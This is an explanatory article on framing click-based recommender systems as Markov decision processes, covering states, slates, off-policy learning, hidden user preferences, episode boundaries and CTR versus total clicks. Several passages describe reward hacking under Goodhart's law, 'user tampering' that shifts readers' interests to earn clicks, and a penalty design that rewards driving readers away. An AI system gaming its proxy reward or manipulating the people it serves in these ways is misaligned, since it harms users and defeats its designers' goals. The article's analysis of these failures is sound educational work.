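# Click-through-rate recommenders as Markov decision processes, and how their reward can be hacked

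## Recommenders, clicks and Markov decision processes

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as news stories, videos or products, to show a user. A large service holds far more items than anyone could look through, so the recommender largely determines what each user sees. Most recommenders learn from what users did before, and clicks are among the easiest actions to record. Engineers can describe a recommender that learns to get clicks as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions. This specifies exactly what the system maximises, which makes it easier to find where the system can go wrong.

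### Candidates, scores and clicks

Large recommenders work in stages, because running the most accurate model over every item at every visit would take too much computation. For example, X (formerly Twitter) released code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and the notes published with an update in May describe how it works (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from elsewhere that match the user's past activity. It then removes posts such as duplicates, those the user has already seen and those from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability of fifteen different responses, including a like, a reply, a click and a block. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for responses such as likes and negative for blocks and reports,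 and adds up the results to score the post. After an adjustment that stops one author from filling the feed, the system shows the posts with the highest scores.

Outsiders cannot check all of this. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the released code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Still, the sequence of gathering, filtering, scoring and showing is common across the industry.

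An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Each service must define what counts as a showing; YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a video's thumbnail (its small preview picture) stays on the screen for more than a second. The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, so 40 clicks from 1,000 impressions give a CTR of 4%. Half of all channels and videos on YouTube have a CTR between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*.

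Click-through rate (CTR) depends on the audience as much as on the item. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives the example of a video that starts with 10,000 impressions, mostly among loyal fans, and a CTR of 9%. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and a CTR of 3.5%, so clicks have risen from 900 to 3,500 even though the rate has fallen. A system that maximises the rate may therefore behave differently from one that maximises the number of clicks.

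### The parts of a Markov decision process

MDPs are the usual starting point of reinforcement learning, the family of methods by which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard definitions. Take a news app that shows its reader one story at each visit. Its MDP has five parts, which textbooks write together as (S, A, T, R, γ):

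- S is the set of states. A state s is what the recommender records about the reader and the context when it chooses, such as the last few stories the reader opened and the time of day.
- A is the set of actions. Here an action a is a story to show. In an app that shows several stories at once, the action is the whole list, or slate.
- T gives the transition probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′ if the recommender shows story a in state s.
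- R is the reward. If a click counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then the expected reward R(s, a) is the probability that a reader in state s clicks on story a.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the next step's reward counts against the present one's.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If earlier events also matter, a designer can always include them in the state, but a larger state makes learning harder.

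A policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to a recommendation. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted by the discount factor:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the recommender is myopic and maximises only the immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, a click ten visits from now counts about a third as much as a click today. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so a γ of 0.9 suits a reader who will stay for around ten more visits.

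The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return that the recommender can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy the values, written Q*, obey the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

The left side is the value of showing story a in state s. The first term on the right is the expected immediate reward, which is the chance of a click. The Σ sums over every possible next state s′, weighting each by its probability T(s′ | s, a). In each next state, the recommender will pick the best available story, a′, whose value is maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′). The discount γ scales down this second term. Once the values are known, the best policy is to show the story with the highest Q* in each state.

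A small case shows the equation at work. Suppose that the app has two kinds of story, reports and gossip, and that its state holds only the kind it showed last. The click probabilities are made up:

| Last story shown | Chance of a click on a report | Chance of a click on gossip |
|---|---|---|
| A report | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gossip | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Gossip gets more clicks than another report from a reader who has just seen a report, but it leaves that reader less likely to click on anything at the next visit. A myopic recommender compares only the two numbers in the current row, so it alternates between gossip and reports forever, averaging 0.09 clicks per impression.

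With γ = 0.9, a recommender that shows only reports has a return of 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.10 + … = 1.00. After gossip, the best it can do is go back to reports, which gives a return of 0.06 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.96. So in the first row a report has the value 0.10 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 1.00, and gossip has the value 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.984. The report is slightly better, and a recommender that sticks to reports gets 0.10 clicks per impression, more than the myopic one. Reports are better whenever γ is above 0.5, because gossip gains 0.02 of a click now but loses 0.04 at the next visit, which is weighted by γ.

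Real services do not have such a table. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, models recommendation as an MDP in which each action is a list of six items and the transition probabilities are unknown. The recommender therefore has to learn from experience. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action. After every step, it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. In small problems, the estimates converge to values that satisfy the Bellman equation. Murphy warns that they may diverge when a neural network approximates them, and any service with millions of users and items needs some approximation.

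### Predictors, bandits and MDPs

Many recommenders do not use the transition probabilities. The three common ways to treat recommendation differ in how they assume a recommendation affects the person who sees it.

The oldest approach is prediction. Researchers traditionally treated recommendation as a classification or prediction problem, according to *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021). A model learns from past impressions how likely a given user is to click on a given item, and the service shows the items with the highest probabilities. The scoring formula X describes takes this approach, since every term in it is the probability of a response to the post being scored. Good predictors use the user's recent history, so their output changes as the user's interests change. But the choice of item ignores the possibility that earlier recommendations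 helped to cause that change, or that the current one will cause another.

A contextual bandit adds learning by trial. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pays best while paying to play them. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied the idea to the news box on Yahoo's front page. At each visit, the algorithm observes features of the user and the available articles (the context), picks one article, and receives a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An article's expected payoff is therefore its CTR. The payoff doesn't show whether the user would have clicked on a different article, so the algorithm must sometimes try articles whose appeal is uncertain. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated CTR and picks the article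 with the highest total. On more than 33 million recorded events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that had no information about the user.

Li and colleagues write about maximising clicks in the long run, but in a bandit, earlier choices affect later clicks only through what the algorithm learns. Murphy expresses this assumption as a formula in which the probability of the next context does not depend on the last context or action. In the news app, this would mean that showing gossip today does not affect who opens the app tomorrow or their frame of mind. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption when they test algorithms on recorded traffic, treating interactions as independent draws from one distribution. They remark that this may be reasonable for different users. The assumption is harder to defend for one user who comes back every morning.

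In an MDP, a recommendation can change the next state, and the recommender takes this into account when choosing what to recommend. Shani, Brafman and Heckerman proposed an MDP-based recommender in 2005, but Afsar and colleagues explain that the approach was impractical at scale for years, until reinforcement learning with deep neural networks made large sets of states and actions manageable.

There is good evidence that recommendations can have a large effect on later behaviour. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a Spotify system that recommends podcasts for the listening habits they may start over the next two months. They observe that people often do not stick with the shows they are most likely to try. In one A/B test, which compared users of the new and old systems, the new system raised average listening time from recommendations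 over 60 days by 81% for the users it affected. Optimizing for later listening could not have produced this gain if recommendations had no effect on later behaviour.

Even so, the same paper reports that the industry's algorithms are "almost invariably" trained on short-term metrics. Part of the reason is that long-term effects are hard to detect through the noise. Maystre and colleagues compare estimating the long-term effect of one recommendation to measuring what a single unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. Another reason is that separate teams each tune their own page for immediate results. So most recommenders in use are closer to predictors or bandits than to full MDPs. Their recommendations still affect the user's state, even though the model leaves out those transitions. The myopic recommender in the news app, for example, moves its reader from one row of the table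 to the other at every visit, but doesn't take that effect into account when it chooses what to show.

### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Readers open a news app to learn something or to pass the time pleasantly, and the publisher wants them to find the app worth keeping. Neither is easy to measure, and the evidence arrives late. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) note in *Impatient Bandits* that the full long-term reward can take several weeks to observe. A click can be observed immediately, so it serves as a proxy reward, a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer or the user values.

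CTR may be a good proxy for a while. If headlines describe their stories fairly, people click on what interests them, and a high CTR is a sign of a good story. The proxy starts to fail when the system selects hard for clicks. Suppose 100 readers see an honest headline, and 8 click and 6 of those read to the end. Another 100 see a teasing headline, and 12 click but only 2 of those read to the end. A click reward ranks the teasing story higher. The more thoroughly the recommender searches for clicks, the more teasing stories it will find, and writers who watch their click numbers will supply more of them. YouTube tells video makers to recognise clickbait by this pattern of high CTR and low average viewing time.

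The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The corresponding failure in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward while lowering the value it was meant to stand for. Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2022. Murphy illustrates reward hacking with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine rewarded only for making paper clips turns the world into a paper-clip factory. Reward hacking can happen even when the learning algorithm works perfectly and the reward is computed without error, because the fault lies in what the designer chose to reward.

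Looking further ahead does not necessarily help readers. In the news app, a higher γ led to more reports and less gossip, but only because of the numbers in the table. If gossip had made readers more eager to click on gossip, the same equation could have led the app to show it, even if that meant fewer clicks at first. The calculation counts only clicks, so what is good for the reader matters only when it affects clicks.

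A designer chooses what the state records, which actions are available, what counts as reward and how heavily to discount the future. The transitions depend on how people respond, so the designer can only model them, well or badly, or leave them out. The question is which of these parts can make a click reward go wrong, and how.

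## Defining the state, the actions and the transitions

The state comes first in a specification because the transitions, the reward and the policy all take it as an input. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) sets two requirements for the state. It should predict how the user will respond to the next recommendation, and it should predict the next state so well that adding older history would hardly improve the forecast. The second requirement is the Markov assumption in practical terms. Designers have tried to meet these requirements with lists of recent items, counts of clicks, and summaries that a neural network learns.

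### Summarising a user's history

In the simplest design, the state is a list of the last few items the user chose. Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2013 online copy of a 2002 conference paper) used this design in *An MDP-Based Recommender System* for Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop. Their state holds a customer's last k choices in order, and they tried values of k from 1 to 5.

A longer list carries more information but leaves less data for each state. After Shani and colleagues removed rarely bought titles, their purchase data covered 116 books and 10,820 customers. With k = 3 there are 116³ possible sequences, or about 1.56 million, so most never occur in the data. Shani and colleagues partly made up for this by pooling similar sequences. For example, what people bought after books w, y and z also counted as evidence about what people would buy after x, y and z. Their model predicted the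 next purchase better than a version that ignored the order of purchases. But this state still omits everything before the last k choices, and everything the customer saw but did not choose.

A state that lists items suits books better than news. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DRN*, built a recommender for a commercial news app, where the average story got its last click 4.1 hours after publication. A state that listed stories would be out of date by the next morning, before the recommender had seen enough readers in that state to learn what they do next. So Zheng and colleagues count properties of the stories a reader clicked on, such as the topic, the publisher and the people mentioned. They track 413 numbers over each of five periods (the last hour, 6 hours, 24 hours, week and year), or 2,065 in total. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender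 Systems*, describe the general form of this state as a table of clicks in n categories over m time windows.

Counts over several time windows can reveal changes in a reader's interests. One reader in the data of Zheng and colleagues moved from politics to entertainment and technology over ten weeks. That reader would appear to have three steady interests in a yearly total, but the weekly counts show which are current.

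Click counts don't record the order of clicks within a window or what the service offered. A reader with no clicks on science may have skipped fifty science stories or may never have seen one, and these two cases call for different recommendations. Adding impression counts distinguishes them with little extra work.

The third design trains a neural network to compress the history. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a YouTube recommender whose state is a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which processes events one at a time, updates the list after each one:

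new state = z ⊙ tanh(old state) + i ⊙ tanh(Wu)

Here u is a list of numbers that represents the latest video, W is a matrix the network learns, tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The "gates" z and i contain numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the old state and the latest video. The new state keeps little of the old information where z is close to 0 and takes in little from the latest video where i is close to 0.

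Training adjusts the gates so that the state keeps information that helps earn reward. This can preserve patterns that no designer would have thought to count, but it is hard to tell from the state's values what information has been lost. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out videos that earned no reward, including those the user did not click on, because they assume that users rarely notice them. A user who ignored football videos all week therefore has the same state as one who was never shown any, if their histories are otherwise the same.

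Other learned states include more than clicks. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) feeds clicks, skips, viewing times and return visits into a recurrent network. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) give their music recommender's network the share of each past track that the listener played, whether they liked it, and whether they found it themselves or got it from the recommender.

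### Influence on the user as a parameter

Shani and colleagues then built a complete MDP from their lists of purchases. The action is to recommend one book. The reward is the shop's profit on whatever the customer buys next, whether or not the shop recommended it. They illustrate the benefit of looking ahead with an electronics shop. Recommending a video camera may earn the shop more than recommending a video recorder, even if customers are slightly less likely to buy the camera, because camera owners come back for accessories.

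They built the transitions in two steps. First, they estimated from sales data how likely a customer in state s is to buy each book without any recommendation. Call this unaided probability p(x | s) for book x. Then they assumed that recommending a book makes people more likely to buy it and less likely to buy anything else. If the shop recommends book x in state s, the probabilities for the next purchase are:

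- for the recommended book x: α × p(x | s), with α greater than 1
- for every other book y: β × p(y | s), with β less than 1

The probabilities must still add up to 1, so α determines β:

β = (1 − α p(x | s)) / (1 − p(x | s))

For example, suppose that 10% of customers in some state would buy a book without a recommendation and that α is 2. Recommending the book raises its probability to 20%. The combined probability of the other books falls from 90% to 80%, so β is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Shani and colleagues used the same α for every book and state but calculated β separately for each combination.

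So influence on the user was already a parameter of the model in 2002, and the model would be pointless without it. If α were 1, β would be 1 too, so the customer would do the same thing whatever the shop recommended, and every action would have the same value.

Recommendations have limited influence in this model, though. A recommendation multiplies the customer's existing probability of buying a book, so it has no effect if that probability is zero. It also affects later choices only through the purchase itself. Someone who bought a book because the shop recommended it moves to the same state as someone who went looking for it, so the model predicts the same future choices for both. If a recommended purchase is weaker evidence of the customer's taste, this prediction will be wrong.

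Shani and colleagues chose α by assumption, since their data came from a site without recommendations. They could not test the MDP on old sales records either. Such records can be used to check whether a model predicts what people bought, but an MDP recommends what is most valuable to the shop, which may be something else. The 2002 paper therefore tested only the predictions. For the journal version, Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005) ran the MDP and a purely predictive recommender at Mitos at the same time, on different customers, and concluded that the results supported the MDP's commercial value. They also found purchase sequences that a shop could plan around. People who bought novels by Roger Zelazny, a science fiction writer who drew on myths, often went on to buy books about Greek or Hindu mythology, but the reverse did not appear to happen.

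### From single items to slates

Recommending one book at a time kept the computation manageable. A news app usually shows a whole list of stories, which makes the number of possible actions much larger. If the app picks 10 stories from 1,000 and their order matters, it has 1,000 choices for the first place, 999 for the second, and so on down to 991 for the tenth. That gives about 10³⁰ possible lists, far too many for the app to try each one.

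Plain Q-learning cannot work here because it keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. It could never try all the slates, and trying one would not improve its estimate for another that differed by a single story. Even with perfect estimates, it would have to find the highest of 10³⁰ values while the page loaded.

Ie and colleagues deal with this by calculating the value of a slate from the values of its items. Their method, SlateQ, rests on two assumptions:

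- The user chooses at most one item from each slate.
- The reward and the next state depend only on the item the user chose, and not on the rest of the slate.

The value of showing slate A in state s is then:

Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from slate A in state s. Q̄(s, i) is the expected return once the user has picked that item, including rewards from later visits. The slate's value is the sum of P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i) over its items and the option of choosing nothing. The recommender therefore has to learn only one value per item in each state. The choice probabilities come from a click predictor, which most services already have.

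An example from the paper, with news stories in place of abstract items, shows how appeal and value interact. Suppose the app shows two stories at a time, and readers choose among the options in proportion to their appeal. A gossip story has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8 once opened. Two reports each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. Choosing nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. A slate with the gossip story and one report is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.65. A slate with both reports is worth slightly more, (1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, even though readers are less likely to open either story. The gossip story takes clicks away from a report with a higher long-term value. The common shortcut of ranking stories by appeal times value misses the best slate, because it puts the gossip story first, with 1.6 against 1 for each report. Ie and colleagues show that an exact method can find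 the best slate quickly for choice models of this type.

In a simulation with slates of three items, ordinary Q-learning treated each of the 1,140 possible slates as a separate action and earned 2.2% more than random slates. A simple version of SlateQ earned 6.3% more than random slates in about a sixth of the training time. In a three-week test on a small share of YouTube's users, SlateQ produced significantly more engagement than the existing myopic system.

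The assumption of a single choice is reasonable for video, since people watch one video at a time, but the assumption that only the chosen item matters is harder to accept. Ie and colleagues call it a simplification and concede that a thumbnail can make a user curious even without a click. In a news app, the headlines are themselves content, and a reader who scrolls past ten headlines about crime may become more worried about crime without opening a single story. SlateQ treats an unopened headline only as competition for the click, so it cannot attribute a change in the reader to that headline.

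### Learning from another policy's logs

A recommender learns its values or its policy from data, and most of the available data comes from older recommenders. This data is biased because it records how users responded to what the old system showed them and contains little information about everything else. Chen and colleagues had to solve this problem at YouTube, where their recommender chose from millions of videos and learned from logs that several other systems had produced.

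Their learning method, REINFORCE, adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that followed it. In its basic form, it assumes that the policy being trained also chose the actions in the data. To show what goes wrong when an older policy chose them, Chen and colleagues simulated ten items with rewards from 1 to 10. The old policy favoured bad items, showing the worst one 10 times in 55 and the best one only once. Without a correction, the new policy settles on probabilities proportional to the reward times the old policy's frequency. This product is 10 × 1 for the best item and 1 × 10 for the worst, so both get the same probability, about 4.5%. The two middle items get the most, about 14% each.

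The correction gives each logged event a weight:

weight = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

In this formula, π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would recommend item a in state s, and β(a | s) is the probability that the old policy did so. (This β is not the β in the bookshop model.) If the new policy shows a video 5% of the time and the old one showed it 1% of the time, each logged showing counts five times. In the simulation, the corrected policy learned to choose the best item every time.

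The other systems had not recorded their probabilities, so Chen and colleagues trained a second output of the network to estimate β from the logged choices. They also capped the weights at about 20, because a rare video with a few lucky clicks could otherwise dominate training. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all later recommendations, and adjust for how often each policy leads users into a given state. Because these products vary so much, Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation. As a result, the return they attribute to a video partly reflects what the old systems recommended after it. Matveev and colleagues keep the ratios for several later steps, which gave a higher estimated reward than a single ratio on a large public music-listening dataset.

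YouTube shows many videos at once, so Chen and colleagues also adapted the method to slates, with assumptions much like those of SlateQ. A policy that learns to choose one item puts nearly all its probability on the best and doesn't learn much about which should come second. They therefore train on the probability that a video appears at least once in K independent draws from the policy, which is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. This multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, the update is 16 times larger for a video whose probability is near zero, but about half its normal size once the probability reaches 20%. Above that, updates for the video keep shrinking, so other good videos can gain. In a second simulation, one item had a reward of 10, another 9, and eight others 1 each. The usual correction put almost all the probability on the best item. The adapted one split it roughly 60 to 40 between the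 best two, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), whose numbers were read off a chart.

In live tests, the basic correction nearly tripled the number of suggestions from outside the recommender's most-suggested videos. Users watched 0.53% more videos, although total viewing time did not change significantly. The adaptation to slates then raised viewing time by 0.85%. According to the survey, each improved system served as the baseline for the next test, so the gains cannot simply be added up.

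A service can use reinforcement learning without planning ahead. Matveev and colleagues observe that some deployed systems, such as OneRec, in practice learn to match the service's own ranking model instead of optimising long-term reward. One has to look at what a recommender maximises to know whether it takes transitions into account.

### Alice, Bob and the hidden user state

All the designs so far build the state from recorded behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans show what this misses using two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Both have received the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all three, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. If the platform now recommends an article on federal politics to both, Alice is more likely to click on it, but the recommender has the same state for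 both students and must make the same prediction.

Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable θ for the user's interests and opinions, which the recommender does not record. The hidden state θ affects the next recorded state, because interests affect clicks. The recommendation affects the next θ, because what people read can change what interests them. Kasirzadeh and Evans say only that the model must allow for this second effect, and leave open how strong it is.

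A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the recorded state is not Markov. Suppose half the people with this record are like Alice and have a 30% chance of clicking on any article about federal politics. The other half are like Bob and have a 5% chance. The platform shows all of them one such article. Of those who click, 86% are like Alice, so their average chance of clicking on another is 26%. Among those who don't click, the average is 16%.

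Now suppose that everyone opens three more articles about student politics, which both types like equally. If the state holds only the last three clicks, it is the same for everyone again. But one group still has a 26% chance of clicking on federal politics, and the other has a 16% chance. An event that is no longer in the state still predicts what happens next, which the Markov assumption rules out.

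The standard model for such cases is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state, only observations that depend on it, such as clicks. The best it can do is keep a probability for each possible hidden state and update these probabilities after every observation, as in the calculation above. Together, the probabilities are called a belief, which can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. But updating the belief correctly requires correct assumptions about how θ affects clicks and how recommendations change θ, and these assumptions can be checked only against what users do.

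Designers acknowledge the hidden state and mostly work around it. Wang and colleagues at Kuaishou describe their users as a partially observable environment, then learn from an encoding of each user's profile and history. Ie and colleagues say their summary of past behaviour captures parts of the hidden state. They argue that this is usually good enough, because engineers have spent years choosing features that predict clicks, and more history would rarely improve the forecast much. *Fairness Begins with State* (2026) argues instead that the recorded history is a distorted picture of what people want, because users can click only on what they see, they follow the crowd, and popular items get shown more. The paper proposes estimating users' true preferences first and then choosing recommendations.

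The two positions partly reflect different goals. A state can be good enough to predict clicks and still contain little information about the person. Suppose one reader opens stories about a disease out of curiosity and another out of fear, and both click equally often now and later. Their click records cannot distinguish them. A recommender can maximise clicks without making that distinction, but anyone who wants the app to be good for its readers needs to make it.

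A recommender can also change θ without representing it, because Q-learning estimates a story's value from the clicks that follow, whatever caused them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the change user tampering when it becomes a means to more reward.

Ie and colleagues designed their simulation so that consuming an item shifts the user's interest in its topic, usually upward if the user already liked that topic. High-quality items also leave users more of their time budget to consume others. The best policy that looked ahead recommended items of clearly higher quality than the myopic policy did, and got 5% more engagement. Steering users towards better topics increased engagement here because the designers had made quality prolong the session.

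### Where an episode ends

A designer must also decide when an episode ends. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the recommender adds up rewards, and nothing that happens afterward affects the return.

Many designs end the episode when the user leaves. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation*, represent leaving as an absorbing state, one that the user never exits and that brings no reward. They estimate two probabilities for each item: r, the chance of a click, and q, the chance that the user quits after seeing it. The expected number of clicks in a session is:

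r₁ + (1 − q₁)r₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)r₃ + …

The user can click on an item only if they are still in the session. If the chance of a click, r, and the chance of leaving, q, are the same at every step and the session has no maximum length, the expected number of clicks is r/q. Suppose that gossip in the news app has a 12% chance of a click and a 10% chance of driving the reader away, while reports have 10% and 5%. A session of gossip then brings 1.2 clicks on average, and a session of reports brings 2. On a large e-commerce platform, planning sessions in this way raised total clicks by over 7%.

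Designers can also choose what counts as a session. Matveev and colleagues treat each unbroken run of recommended tracks as an episode. If a listener searches for a song, the episode ends, but the search stays in the state. Under this rule, a recommendation that prompts a listener to search for music gets no credit for what the listener finds.

Longer episodes capture slower effects. Chen and colleagues add up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. In their live test, Ie and colleagues followed users across visits for up to a fixed number of days, and the Spotify system described in the previous section used a two-month horizon. Wang and colleagues record the end of each session but ignore it in their objective, as if every user came back forever.

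The episode boundary determines which harms and benefits the recommender can learn about. If the episode ends with the session, a reader who goes to bed and one who deletes the app in disgust both have a future value of zero. A longer episode corrects this, but it also gives the recommender an incentive to cause slow changes in its users, including unwelcome ones, because the clicks those changes produce now count toward its reward.

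### A specification for the news app

With these choices, the news app's MDP can be more realistic than the original two-row table. The reward and the discount factor keep their simple values for now.

| Part | Choice for the news app | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State s | Clicks and impressions for 12 topics over the last hour, 6 hours, day, week and year; the last three stories opened; the time of day | The order of older clicks, and the reasons for any click |
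| Hidden user state θ | The reader's interests, beliefs and moods, which affect clicks and may change with what the reader sees | The recommender records none of this |
| Actions A | An ordered slate of 10 stories from 1,000 candidates, about 10³⁰ possibilities | Stories that did not make it into the candidates |
| Transitions T | The reader opens one story or none, and the app updates its counts; the recommender learns the probabilities from logs | Lasting effects of headlines that the reader saw but did not open |
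| Reward R | 1 for a click, 0 otherwise | Whether the story was worth reading |
| Discount factor γ | 0.9 per visit | Most of the value of clicks more than about 20 visits away |
| End of episode | The reader has stayed away for 30 days | Readers who return after a longer break |

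## Turning clicks into a reward, and choosing how far ahead to look

The news app's specification gives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so its undiscounted return is the number of clicks. Maximizing this return is different from maximizing CTR, which a publisher might ask for, because CTR is a ratio and a policy can raise it while lowering the number of clicks.

### Total clicks and click-through rate

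Suppose the app has two equal-sized groups of readers and each group gets 100 impressions. The first group clicks on 20% of them and the second on 4%, so the app gets 24 clicks from 200 impressions, a CTR of 12%. If the second group leaves, the app gets 20 clicks from 100 impressions. Its CTR rises to 20%, but it loses four clicks and half its readers.

Clicks can also rise while CTR falls, as with the YouTube video that reached a wider audience. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment in which Microsoft moved a block of links on the MSN home page from near the bottom to a higher position. The block's clicks rose by 74%, but its impressions rose by 200%, so its CTR fell by 40%. Clicks on the whole page hardly changed, and revenue went up because the block earned more per click than the blocks that lost clicks to it.

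Whoever defines the reward must also choose which parts of the site to count clicks from. According to *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), better recommendations on Google News took clicks from other parts of the page without increasing the site's total clicks. A team that counted only clicks on its own recommendations would have judged the change a success.

Click-through rate and total clicks rank policies in the same order when the number of impressions is fixed, since every policy's clicks are divided by the same number. In a test at Meta, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, kept impressions about equal between the two groups. Their reward was a conversion, such as a purchase or a subscription, and the number of conversions and the conversion rate rose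 together, by 4–10%. Outside such a test, a recommender usually affects the number of impressions, because its choices influence how long people stay and whether they come back.

CTR can be calculated in two ways. If one reader clicks 9 times in 90 impressions and another clicks 5 times in 10, the overall CTR is 14%, but the average of the two readers' CTRs is 30%. Dmitriev and colleagues prefer the average for experiments because it gives heavy users no extra weight and usually lets experimenters detect smaller changes. They recommend always reporting clicks and impressions alongside it.

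### A ratio as a charge on every impression

Standard MDP methods cannot directly maximize a ratio such as CTR, because the Bellman equation works for expected sums of rewards, as Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) explain in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. In the news app, an impression with a 15% chance of a click raises a CTR of 12% but lowers a CTR of 20%. The impression's effect on CTR depends on everything else the policy does, so no fixed reward can represent it.

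There is a way around this, which *Optimal Nudging* (2015) traces to a result from 1962. Let ρ (rho) be the highest CTR that any policy can reach. The policies that maximise CTR are then the same ones that maximise

clicks − ρ × impressions

No policy can make this expression positive, because the policy's clicks divided by its impressions would then be more than ρ, the highest possible CTR. The best policy has a CTR of ρ, so it makes the expression exactly zero, and every worse policy makes it negative.

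The value of ρ isn't known in advance, so the algorithm starts with a guess, subtracts it from the reward for each impression, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, and updates the guess. Suppose the app can choose which of the two groups to serve, and the first guess is the current CTR of 0.12. The expected reward per impression is then 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 for the first group and 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08 for the second. The best policy serves only the first group, which raises the CTR to 0.20, and this becomes the new guess. With 0.20 subtracted per impression, the best total reward is zero, so the algorithm stops.

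Maximizing CTR amounts to implicitly subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every impression. If that amount is 0.20, a click gives a reward of 0.80 and an impression without a click gives −0.20. Dividing both rewards by 0.80 turns them into 1 and −0.25 and doesn't change which policy is best.

Some designers add such a penalty deliberately, to discourage recommendations that people ignore. If the number of impressions is fixed, the penalty doesn't change the best policy. With a click probability q and a penalty p, the expected reward is q − p(1 − q), which always rises with q. But the penalty matters if readers can leave, because an impression has a negative expected reward whenever q is below p/(1 + p), which is 0.20 for a penalty of 0.25. With that penalty, each impression for the second group has an expected reward of about −0.20, whereas a reader who has left brings zero. The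 recommender therefore gets more reward if those readers leave, and could learn to drive them away. With a reward of 0 for no click, their departure would always reduce its expected total reward.

### Rewards per session and per user

A designer can also count clicks per session or per user. Clicks per session is another ratio, and it may rise because people have trouble finding what they want. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that a bug in Bing once gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

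To interpret such results, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of searches into three factors:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

They recommend increasing sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. Searches per session should go down, as long as people still find what they need. Clicks in a news app can also be split into sessions per user and clicks per session, although more clicks per session may be a good sign there, since many readers open the app to browse. A reward of 1 per click is the same whether the click comes from a longer session or an extra visit.

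A session's total reward can still be a useful training target. Matveev and colleagues trained their music recommender to maximise the discounted sum of rewards in a session. On recorded data, the recommender had a higher estimated return than models trained only to predict listeners' choices.

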